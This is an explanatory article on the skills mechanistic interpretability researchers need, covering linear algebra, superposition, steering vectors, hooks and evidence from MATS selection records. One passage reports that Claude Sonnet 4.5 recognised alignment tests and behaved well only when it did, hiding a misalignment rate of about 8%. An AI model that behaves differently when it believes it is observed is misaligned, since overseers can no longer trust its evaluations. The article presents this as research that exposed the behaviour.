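# The skills of mechanistic interpretability researchers

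## What mechanistic interpretability researchers do

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model works, using its weights and activations. The weights are numbers learned during training. A large language model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. An activation is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that the model computes internally while processing an input. Engineers choose a model's architecture and training data, but nobody writes down the procedure the trained model uses to answer a question, so researchers have to work it out from the weights and activations.

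Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers about image classifiers. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), he wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, then the dominant method, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. Some of the group later moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they switched from studying image models to studying language models. Most of the field now studies transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

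### From tokens to a prediction

Before a transformer processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position, and every layer adds its output to this stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and a layer can affect later layers only through what it adds to the stream.

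The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from some token positions to others. An MLP layer works on each position separately, passing its vector through a large bank of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula converts those scores into probabilities, as Nelson Elhage explains on the blog Made of Bugs. To generate text, a program uses those probabilities to pick a token, appends it and runs the model again.

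Elhage and colleagues start with a transformer that has no layers, which helps show what layers are for. This model embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Because no information can move between positions, the best it can do is predict what usually follows the current token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Any better prediction has to come from the layers. Their outputs are added together, so a researcher can separate the contributions. In course notes from the Bau Lab, the final prediction is written as a sum of component outputs, so a researcher can measure how much a particular head raised or lowered the score of a particular word.

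### What researchers look for, and with what

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's computation, that the model represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. One example might be that the text is in French. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, although researchers once hoped to find each feature in its own neuron.

One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about 100 neurons for every dimension they can use to pass information on.

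A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example involves induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", they find the token that followed an earlier "A" and raise the score of that token, "B". Elhage and colleagues found that these heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers, because an induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer.

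The linear probe, one of three tools that researchers use constantly, is a linear classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. A probe's success suggests that the activations contain the information, but doesn't show that the model uses it. Success can also be misleading about whether the information is there at all. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall early probing methods that seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

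A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few learned features. Researchers have to name a property before they can train a probe for it, whereas an SAE produces a long list of unlabelled candidate features. They then have to work out what each feature stands for, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

An attribution graph shows the estimated influences between features that lead a model to a particular output. To draw one, researchers usually train a second, more readable network to stand in for parts of the original model, so the graph describes an approximation of it. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, the start-up Goodfire reported 59% token accuracy for its best network of this kind, in line with the results of the Anthropic researchers who introduced the method.

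### How much causal evidence "mechanistic" requires

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defined the field in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as "using the internals of a model to understand it". This definition includes nearly everything except black-box methods, which study a model only through its inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning.

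Other researchers define mechanistic work more strictly. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a narrow technical sense, which covers only work that identifies causal mechanisms inside the model, and a broad one, which covers any description of its internals. They add that people also use the label for a social group, whatever its members' methods. A probe that detects French is mechanistic only in the broad sense. To meet the narrow definition, a researcher would have to intervene on the model, for example by activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run into another to see how the output changes. A still stricter proposal would count only work that traces the whole causal path from input to output. Most early work doesn't meet that standard, including the work on induction heads, because the usual account doesn't explain how the model recognises that the sequence is a repeating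 pattern.

The choice of verb matters more than the choice of label. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that saying a circuit computes a function, or that a feature controls a capability, is a causal claim and needs causal evidence. Researchers seem to provide this evidence inconsistently. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers and found none with a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would support a causal conclusion. The papers tended to report scores instead, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, not at random, but a further audit by two human coders, with a sample of 30, suggested the same pattern.

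### Two aims

Researchers who pursue ambitious reverse engineering try to explain most or all of a model's computation in human terms, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. Those who practice pragmatic interpretability work directly on concrete safety problems and judge their work by measurable success on them. The pragmatic approach has become more common recently, and Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had switched to it.

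The leading example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* comes from Anthropic. In the company's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team found a steering vector for this awareness, which is a vector that researchers can add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. When the team subtracted the vector instead, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The team could therefore show that the 0% was misleading without reverse-engineering the whole model.

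### A small project from start to finish

A newcomer can finish a smaller version of the same operation as a project in a few days. Nanda sets a task of about this size for applicants to MATS, a mentoring programme in which newcomers do AI safety research under an experienced researcher. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a problem they choose, plus up to two more hours on a summary.

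Suppose an applicant asks whether GPT-2 Small, an old language model that runs on a laptop, represents the mood of a text as a single direction, and whether that direction affects what the model writes. Choosing this question takes some research taste, which is the trained judgement used to pick promising problems, experiments and explanations. The question is narrow enough to answer in a weekend. Researchers have often studied it, which is fine for practice but would be a weakness in a paper.

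The applicant starts by giving the model cheerful and gloomy openings and reading what it writes. Using a hook (a function attached to a point in a model that can read or change the activation there), the applicant then records the residual stream at a middle layer for 32 cheerful prompts and 32 gloomy ones, averages each group, and subtracts the gloomy average from the cheerful one. This takes only a little linear algebra, but the applicant has to know what the resulting vector could mean. If it captures mood, adding it while the model continues neutral openings should make the continuations more cheerful. A second language model can rate the continuations without being told which ones had the vector added.

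If the ratings go up, the applicant needs harder skills to work out why. The cheerful prompts may have had more exclamation marks, so that the vector mostly encodes punctuation. Any vector of that length might disturb the model enough to change the ratings, so the applicant tries random vectors of the same length. The rater may give high marks to gushing nonsense, which the applicant can discover by reading the texts. The applicant also needs a baseline, a simpler method or control condition against which to compare a result, because just asking for a cheerful text in the prompt may work better than the vector does.

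Such checks rarely give clear-cut results. The vector might work on restaurant reviews but have no effect on news reports, in which case "mood" was probably the wrong word for it. An applicant who suspects that the direction represents praise needs texts that contain praise but aren't cheerful, or the reverse, such as a fond obituary or a gleeful insult. Choosing such texts is a different skill from writing the code that runs them through the model.

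The last step is the write-up, which should claim no more than the evidence supports, show randomly chosen samples beside the striking ones, and report what failed. Nanda similarly describes a good application as one that presents a hypothesis and the evidence for and against it, and explains both clearly. The qualities Nanda lists are clear writing, taste, technical skill, truth-seeking, skepticism and pragmatism.

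### Where knowledge about the skills comes from

That list is Nanda's opinion, and much of what people say about the field's skills also comes from him. He has unusually wide experience, having mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. Still, a guide by a successful practitioner describes what its author believes worked. People who followed similar advice without success seldom write guides, and mentors mainly see the kind of researcher they chose to take on.

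Job postings are some evidence of the skills researchers need, because employers spend money on hiring for them. But postings describe what employers want, and an employer may list a skill out of habit or hire someone who lacks it. Interviews with employers have the same limit. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* describes 23 such interviews, which MATS held in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders.

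Training curricula, such as the coding tutorials of the ARENA course, show what experienced people think a beginner must be able to do. They tend to cover skills that can be taught through exercises with a correct answer, such as building a transformer from scratch. Choosing a problem worth three months of work is very hard to teach this way, so the space a skill takes up in a course is a poor guide to its importance.

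Errors in finished research are more direct evidence about the work itself. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same model behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. For *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an AI agent and human experts checked interpretability research by reading it and running its code. Code that would not run was a common failure, and the most common consistency problem was a missing test of statistical significance. AI agents had produced some of the research, so human researchers did not make all of these mistakes. Such cases show which mistakes do damage, but not how common they are across the field, and a researcher who avoids them all may still produce uninteresting research.

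No study seems to have measured people's skills first and the quality of their interpretability research later. The closest is MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 analyses of the programme's application records, dated 10 May 2026 and hosted separately from the programme's official website. It covers all kinds of AI safety research, including interpretability.

MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* covers eight interpretability mentors or mentoring teams, who picked 41 of 604 applicants for their ranked lists. It excludes Nanda, who runs a separate selection. A language model had scored the applications on several attributes. Mathematics had the strongest association with being picked, with a standardised coefficient of 1.16, followed by relevant research skill at 0.81. Software engineering had almost no association, at 0.09. Among mentors in AI control and oversight, software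 engineering had a stronger association (0.49) than mathematics (0.15). Mentors' choices are better evidence of what they value than their statements are, but they don't measure how the chosen applicants later performed.

Mentors rated the performance of fellows in three cohorts. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares these ratings with scores on a standard coding test, and MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares them with everything measurable in the fellows' applications.

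| Cohort | Coding score as predictor of admission (AUC; 0.5 is chance) | Rank correlation of coding score with mentors' rating | Share of variation in ratings explained by all application features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

The coding test predicted who got into the programme but not who impressed a mentor. Coding may still matter, because the programme used the score in its selection. Most fellows had therefore already met a certain standard, and those who got in with a low score presumably had other strengths. Both effects push the correlation towards zero or below it, even if coding skill helps a great deal. The last column is based on 55 to 67 people per cohort, and no single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

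Mentors scored fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, but a single factor accounts for 60–70% of the variation in those scores. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks well of a fellow rates that fellow higher on everything. Such ratings can separate stronger fellows from weaker ones, but they are little help in identifying which skill made the difference.

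## Linear algebra: treating activations as vectors

MATS's interpretability mentors tended to pick applicants who were strong in mathematics, and most of the mathematics in daily interpretability work is linear algebra. Researchers skilled in it can predict what an operation on activations will do, and what its result will mean, before running it. For example, they know that subtracting the average activation on one group of prompts from the average on another cancels whatever the two groups share.

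Interpretability researchers can usually take a theorem on trust, but they have to notice when it doesn't apply. Being able to prove theorems is a different skill from interpreting a model: a mathematician who can prove that every matrix has a singular value decomposition may not know what the decomposition of a particular attention head would reveal. In a guide for newcomers, Nanda and Smith ask for an intuitive grasp of only a few ideas: a basis, a change of basis, a matrix as a linear map, and a vector space as a geometric object that may have no natural set of axes. They list singular value decomposition, orthogonal matrices and eigenvalues as a bonus.

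### The everyday operations

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results, so (1, 2) · (3, 1) = 3 + 2 = 5. In a transformer, each neuron's input and each logit is a dot product between an activation and a list of weights. A linear probe also computes one. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

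Projecting a vector onto a direction gives the part of the vector that lies along that direction. For example, projecting (3, 4) onto the first axis gives (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4). Researchers often subtract the projection to test whether a model uses a direction. If the model writes worse French after losing its "French" direction, that is some evidence that it was using the direction, although this kind of test can mislead.

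A change of basis describes the same vector with different axes. The vector (1, 1) becomes roughly (1.41, 0) if the first axis runs along the diagonal, so describing it takes one number instead of two. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the axes from data. The first axis follows the direction in which the data vary most, the second follows the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers use PCA to plot 768-dimensional activations in two dimensions.

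The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A rank-1 matrix turns every input into a multiple of one vector. Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks any matrix into a sum of rank-1 matrices. Each one measures the input along one direction, scales the result by a number called the singular value, and outputs it along another direction. Researchers can apply SVD to part of a model to list the directions it reads from and writes to, strongest first. SVD doesn't guarantee that any of these directions corresponds to a human concept.

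### Direct logit attribution

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can use dot products to measure how much each component contributed to a prediction. Suppose a toy model has a three-dimensional residual stream and two possible outputs, "Paris" and "Rome". Each token's logit is the dot product of its output vector with the final residual stream. The output vector for "Paris" minus the one for "Rome" is (0, 1, 1), and three components write to the stream.

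| Component | Vector it writes | Dot product with (0, 1, 1) | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 2) | 0 + 0 + 2 | 2 |
| B | (0, 3, 0) | 0 + 3 + 0 | 3 |
| C | (1, −1, 0) | 0 − 1 + 0 | −1 |

The total is 4, which makes "Paris" about 55 times as likely as "Rome". This method, called direct logit attribution, measures only each component's direct effect on the logits. If B wrote its vector only in response to what A wrote, removing A would lower the total by more than 2.

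The table leaves out the normalisation that most models apply before computing logits. Llama models divide the final vector by its root mean square, which is 2 for the vector (2, 2, 2) here, so they would halve every contribution. GPT-2 first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which would turn (2, 2, 2) into zeros and leave the two cities tied. The tie comes from using such a small example, but it shows why a researcher should check how a model normalises before trusting the sum. Elhage and colleagues merge the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, since it is a fixed linear operation, and treat the division as a single scaling factor that varies from one activation to another.

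In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer without normalisation. The model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" at the end of ACETYLCHOLINE. They split the logits into contributions from the current token and its position, the attention layer and the MLP layer. The top tokens for these three contributions are " Mrs", "ely" and "ATION", but "E" has the highest total because it is the only continuation that gets a fairly high score from all three. A researcher who looked only at each contribution's top token would miss this explanation.

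### Why an attention head splits into two matrices

An attention head determines where to take information from and what to pass on. Programmers usually implement it with four matrices, the query, key, value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues showed that only two products of these matrices matter for understanding what the head computes.

In GPT-2 Small, where the residual stream has 768 dimensions, an attention head's value matrix compresses the vector at each position to 64 numbers. The head takes a weighted average of these shorter vectors across positions, and the output matrix expands the result back to 768. Averaging mixes positions, while the two matrices act on each position's vector separately, so averaging before or after applying the matrices gives the same result. A researcher can therefore multiply the output and value matrices into a single output-value (OV) matrix,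 which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given position.

The weights in the average come from attention scores. To get a score, the head multiplies the current position's vector by the query matrix, multiplies an earlier position's vector by the key matrix, and takes the dot product of the results. Here too, only the product of the two matrices affects the score. This product, called the query-key (QK) matrix, determines where the head attends.

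The OV matrix of a head in GPT-2 Small is 768 by 768, but its rank is at most 64 because the head compresses its input to 64 numbers before writing to the residual stream. At least 704 independent directions in the stream therefore have no effect on the matrix's output. As a result, heads can use separate parts of the stream without interfering with one another.

The split also lets researchers predict a head's mistakes. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK matrix makes the head attend from "in" or "at" back to "keep". The OV matrix then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", because its effect depends only on "keep". The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in one-layer models.

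To find heads that copy tokens, Elhage and colleagues extended the OV matrix to run from input tokens to output logits, then computed its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. A positive eigenvalue here means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. But a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some token's own logit. For example, the matrix with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its second diagonal entry, which is the second token's effect on its own logit, is −1. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

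Experts also get this wrong, and the same team later found a bug in its own software. Swapping the order of two matrices in a product doesn't change the nonzero eigenvalues or the trace (the sum of the diagonal), so computing them in the swapped order gives the same answer and is often much faster. The software used the same shortcut for the Frobenius norm, a measure of a matrix's overall size, but swapping the order can change that norm. If A has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), then AB is all zeros but BA contains a 1. The bug hid some of the connections between heads in one diagram. The corrected version showed that two induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Testing the shortcut on a pair of random matrices would have exposed the error in seconds.

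### How 768 dimensions can hold more than 768 features

Only 768 directions can be exactly orthogonal in a 768-dimensional space, but far more can be nearly orthogonal. If we rotate the axes so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine similarity is the other vector's first coordinate. That vector's 768 squared coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/768, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√768, or 0.036, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Among 5,000 random directions there are about 12.5 million pairs, and probably none has a cosine similarity above 0.2 or below −0.2.

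Superposition depends on this spare room. Suppose a model gives each feature its own random direction and reads a feature with a dot product. Every other active feature of equal strength adds an error of about 0.036 with a random sign. With 20 others active, the errors partly cancel and total about 0.16, which is tolerable when the signal is 1. With 768 active, the noise is as large as the signal. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

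*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. One model had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. This required a nonlinear step after the dot products, which could cut small errors to zero. A purely linear model never used superposition. The networks were tiny and trained on synthetic data, and the paper leaves open how much carries over to real ones.

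A cosine similarity of 0.1 between two directions in GPT-2 Small is nearly three times the typical value of 0.036 for random directions, even though it looks negligible. But anyone who compares a direction with 4,000 unrelated SAE features should expect about 20 of the similarities to be above 0.1 or below −0.1 by chance. The 0.036 figure also doesn't apply to raw activations, which tend to share a large component. Two unrelated texts can have very similar activations until the researcher subtracts the average.

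### Building a steering vector

The mood project described earlier is based on an exercise that Nanda sets for beginners, with 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. Algebra shows why subtracting one group's average activation from the other's might work, if we treat each activation as the sum of a part common to all the prompts, a part due to mood, and a part specific to the individual prompt. Averaging shrinks the prompt-specific parts, subtraction removes the common part, and the difference in mood remains.

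Averaging gives a more accurate steering vector when the spread within each group is small relative to the distance between the groups' true averages. Suppose individual activations typically lie at a distance of 4 from their group's average, while the two true averages are only 1 apart. With 32 prompts in each group, the error in the estimated difference also has a length of about 1 and points in a roughly random direction, so the steering vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.7 with the true difference. Raising that to 0.95 would take about 300 prompts per group.

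More prompts don't help with a systematic difference, such as the extra exclamation marks in the happy prompts. If 24 of the happy prompts contain one and only 8 of the sad ones do, half of the "exclamation mark" direction remains after the subtraction, and the same would be true with 3,000 similar prompts. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns of this contamination by factors that happen to occur together in the data. Superposition can cause side effects even when the data are perfect. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which three independent concepts share two dimensions. They can't all be orthogonal, so steering one must affect another.

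The direct effect of adding the vector is easy to predict. Each logit changes by the vector's dot product with that token's output vector, again apart from normalisation. The later layers are nonlinear, so researchers have to measure their response.

The length of the added vector also matters. If it is orthogonal to the original activation and three times as long, the combined vector is √10, or about 3.2, times as long as the original, and normalisation shrinks the original component to about 32% of its former size. This is probably one reason strong steering produces gibberish. The effect depends on the added vector's length relative to the activation's, so a strength that works at one layer may be far too weak or too strong at another.

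### Features that lie on circles

Some concepts don't fit the assumption behind steering arithmetic that a concept is a single direction, along which a model can have more or less of it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another. They located the circles by grouping SAE features whose directions had high cosine similarity.

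A feature with several dimensions is irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes separates it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might separate in this way, but a circle doesn't, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values. The circle is still linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane inside the larger space, though it isn't a single direction.

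Directions can be badly misleading when activations are arranged in a circle. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, and we take the vector from Monday to Tuesday. Adding it to Thursday doesn't give Friday. It gives a point well outside the circle and shifted back towards Wednesday, because "one day later" points in a different direction at each position. The average of all seven days is the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any day.

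A circular representation is not enough to establish that the model does calendar arithmetic by moving around the circle. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the models used them for this arithmetic. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B uses the same machinery for calendar arithmetic as for ordinary sums. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The results may be compatible, since a circle could supply the inputs to a sum that the model computes elsewhere.

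A smooth curve through the activations for the seven days of the week does not show that the points between them mean anything. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations along such a curve and saw the model's output change smoothly. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that this happens only when they intervened late in the model. When they intervened at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the output barely changed near each day and then changed rapidly between days, as if there were seven separate states.

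They also tested whether the gaps between days on the circle represented the time of day, with Monday evening lying a little way towards Tuesday. The model did represent the time of day, but almost at right angles to the plane of the circle. Clock times shifted activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours. Adding a vector of the same length, built from the part of the difference between late and early activations that lay off the circle, changed the prediction by between one and two hours.

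Uncertainty was another candidate. Given "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved from one of the two days towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. The evidence for seven weekday states is fairly strong, though Gupta and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how reliably low sensitivity to small changes identifies the regions a model actually uses. Weekdays are also discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

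### A curve that the model does use

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a quantity with many more values, the number of characters in the current line of text. Claude 3.5 Haiku can predict where the next line break will come in text wrapped at a fixed width, which requires it to track this count. A linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, but this result doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

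The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a straight line would work badly for the model. If 150 counts lay along one direction with enough space between neighbours, the largest would need enormous activations, and normalisation would then shrink the differences between them. The model also has to compare the count with the width of the line. On a straight line, a dot product would multiply the two numbers, so the result would keep growing as either number grew and wouldn't show when they were nearly equal.

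The model can compare the character count with the line width because it represents each as a curve. The QK matrix of certain attention heads rotates one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is therefore highest when the line is almost full. Several heads do this with different offsets, which together give a finer estimate of the space left. In the model's late layers, the space left and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, and a flat boundary between "fits" and "doesn't fit" predicts line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

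The causal evidence is good. When the researchers replaced the average activation for the true character count with the average for another count, the model's line-break prediction changed, even when they altered only the six dimensions. Deleting those dimensions substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this test is safer here than usual. Other features would normally share the subspace through superposition, but few can do so here because the character count is active almost all the time.

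They first tried probes and patching but made little progress. In hindsight, they had been training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. The linear algebra was sound, but they first had to find the right variables, which they did with an attribution graph. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, have since published code to look for the same curve in downloadable models, including one with only 410 million parameters.

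### Choosing a basis

The residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes its individual coordinates special. Elhage and colleagues explain that rotating the stream together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would not change the model's behaviour. It is therefore usually unhelpful to ask what coordinate 212 represents. The question makes more sense for a neuron in an MLP layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

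The choice of basis can affect whether two features look related. For example, a transformation that leaves (1, 0) alone and turns (0, 1) into (1, 1) raises the cosine similarity of these two orthogonal directions from 0 to 0.71. If every component that reads the stream undoes the transformation first, the model computes exactly what it did before. Such a change preserves dot products between what one component writes and what another reads, but it may alter cosine similarities between two written vectors. Rotations preserve both, which is why Nanda and Smith want newcomers to know how changing to an orthonormal basis differs from other changes of basis.

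Normalisation limits this freedom in real models, because it depends on lengths, which a general transformation changes, but it doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the claim that models represent concepts linearly is a family of claims, which differ in the representations they count as the same. A researcher who reports that two concepts are orthogonal should therefore be able to justify using the ordinary dot product.

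### Large weights that do nothing useful

Multiplying the weights one component uses to write by the weights a later one uses to read gives a virtual weight, the strength of the direct connection between them. Because of superposition, the largest virtual weights aren't reliably the most important. In the one-layer model that Turner and colleagues trained, expanding 2.9 million parameters into all the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits produced about 331 million virtual weights. These connections all pass through a residual stream of 256 dimensions, so training can't set each weight independently, and some, called interference weights, end up large only as a by-product of others.

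The largest direct connection from "IN" to any output token is to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It does little harm in practice because other parts of the model outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues scored weights by effectiveness, which measures how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness, which measures whether removing it makes predictions worse. Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place. Ranking by size sometimes gives sensible results, though. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights favoured pieces of Chinese characters, but for one that responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, they favoured Arabic script.

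Another feature was active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs came directly from the token's position, but the position also reached the feature through the attention layer with the opposite sign, and the two inputs almost cancelled. Anyone who looked only at the direct weights would have reached the plausible but false conclusion that the feature depended on where the token was in the text.

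Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only about 0.01 nats. But nearly half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average, which implies tens of millions of useful connections in a very small model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the number is this high because of the basis, and that a better choice of components would need far fewer connections. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say they studied attribution graphs, which explain one prompt at a time, instead of the model's weights as a whole mainly to avoid interference weights.

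### How much mathematics is enough

Nanda tells newcomers that linear algebra is essential and by far the most valuable general mathematics to learn. He also lists basic probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus, and advises against studying other areas of mathematics except for fun. In their guide, Nanda and Smith say that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required".

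Some research programmes require a good command of optimisation as well as linear algebra. In parameter decomposition, for example, researchers try to split a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few active on any one input. Inventing such a method means defining "simple" and "active" as quantities that a computer can optimise.

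Singular learning theory, which studies how a model's loss changes as its weights move away from their trained values, is further from the usual toolkit. The standard approach approximates the loss as a bowl and measures how steeply it curves in each direction. This approximation fails for neural networks because the loss hardly changes in some directions. Turner and colleagues note that even counting these flat directions is provably insufficient, and that their own effectiveness score relies on the bowl-shaped approximation. The theory's alternative, the local learning coefficient, comes from algebraic geometry and Bayesian statistics. Few newcomers will know either field, and a short introduction to linear algebra won't prepare them to extend the theory.

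Nanda's advice seems right for someone who wants to train probes, build steering vectors or trace a circuit, but wrong for someone who wants to develop singular learning theory. Much research lies between the two. For example, Gupta and colleagues used splines to draw their curve and derivatives to measure sensitivity, and a researcher can learn both when a project requires them. Knowing more advanced mathematics would not necessarily have prevented the mistakes described above. The Frobenius norm is standard in linear algebra courses, and the team that misapplied it included some of the field's most mathematically able researchers.

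## Experiment code: hooks, plots and AI assistants

The mistake with the Frobenius norm was also a wrong line of code, and researchers need code to test nearly every idea in interpretability. They therefore need to be good at exploratory coding, which means writing short, disposable experiments that give results in minutes. In a typical experiment, the researcher loads a model, runs a few prompts, changes something inside the model and draws a plot, which leads to another question.

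Software that other people will maintain needs tests, names that strangers will understand and updates that don't break users' programs. In an exploratory notebook, it's fine to type "position 10" by hand because the name of interest happens to be there, but in a library that would be a bug. This difference may partly explain why MATS's interpretability mentors gave so little weight to software engineering. Exploratory code still has to be correct, since a wrong index produces a wrong plot. Researchers also have to notice when code is no longer disposable, usually because a claim in a paper now depends on it.

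Nanda tells newcomers to aim for a new plot every few minutes if their experiments run fast enough. He suggests looking for a quicker way to get the same information before running any experiment that takes more than 30 minutes, and changing approach after two hours of learning nothing. Most early experiments are guesses, so someone who gets 30 results a day can guess wrong 25 times and still make progress, which isn't possible with one long run each evening.

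### How a hook works

Normally a model computes an activation, uses it in the next step, and the program then discards it. A hook at a named point, such as the input to layer 8, gives the researcher access to it in between. The model runs as usual up to that point, where the library passes the activation to the researcher's function. The function can copy the activation, or it can return a changed version, which the later layers then use as if the model had computed it. In simplified code:

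```
saved = {}

def save(activation, hook):
    saved[hook.name] = copy(activation)

def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, position, :] = saved[hook.name][:, position, :]
    return activation

run(model, clean_prompt,     hook=save,  at="input to layer 8")
run(model, corrupted_prompt, hook=patch, at="input to layer 8")
```

The activation is a block of numbers indexed by prompt, token position and coordinate. Eight prompts of 15 tokens in GPT-2 Small give a block of 8 × 15 × 768. A colon in place of an index means "all of them", so `patch` overwrites all 768 numbers at a single position in every prompt. Without the `copy`, `saved` might refer to the same memory as the live activation, and a later edit would change both.

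Small changes to `patch` allow other common experiments, such as setting the activation to zero, adding a steering vector to it or subtracting its projection onto a direction.

### Activation patching on one sentence

The code above carries out activation patching, which is usually taught with a task called indirect object identification. GPT-2 Small tends to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the widely used TransformerLens library, reports that in a very similar sentence the right name gets a probability of 70% and the wrong one less than 5%.

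The researcher needs a single number to track, and a good choice is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as context that calls for a person's name, cancels out. The experiment takes three runs.

- **Clean run.** The model processes the original sentence, and a hook saves its activations. Suppose the logit difference is 3.
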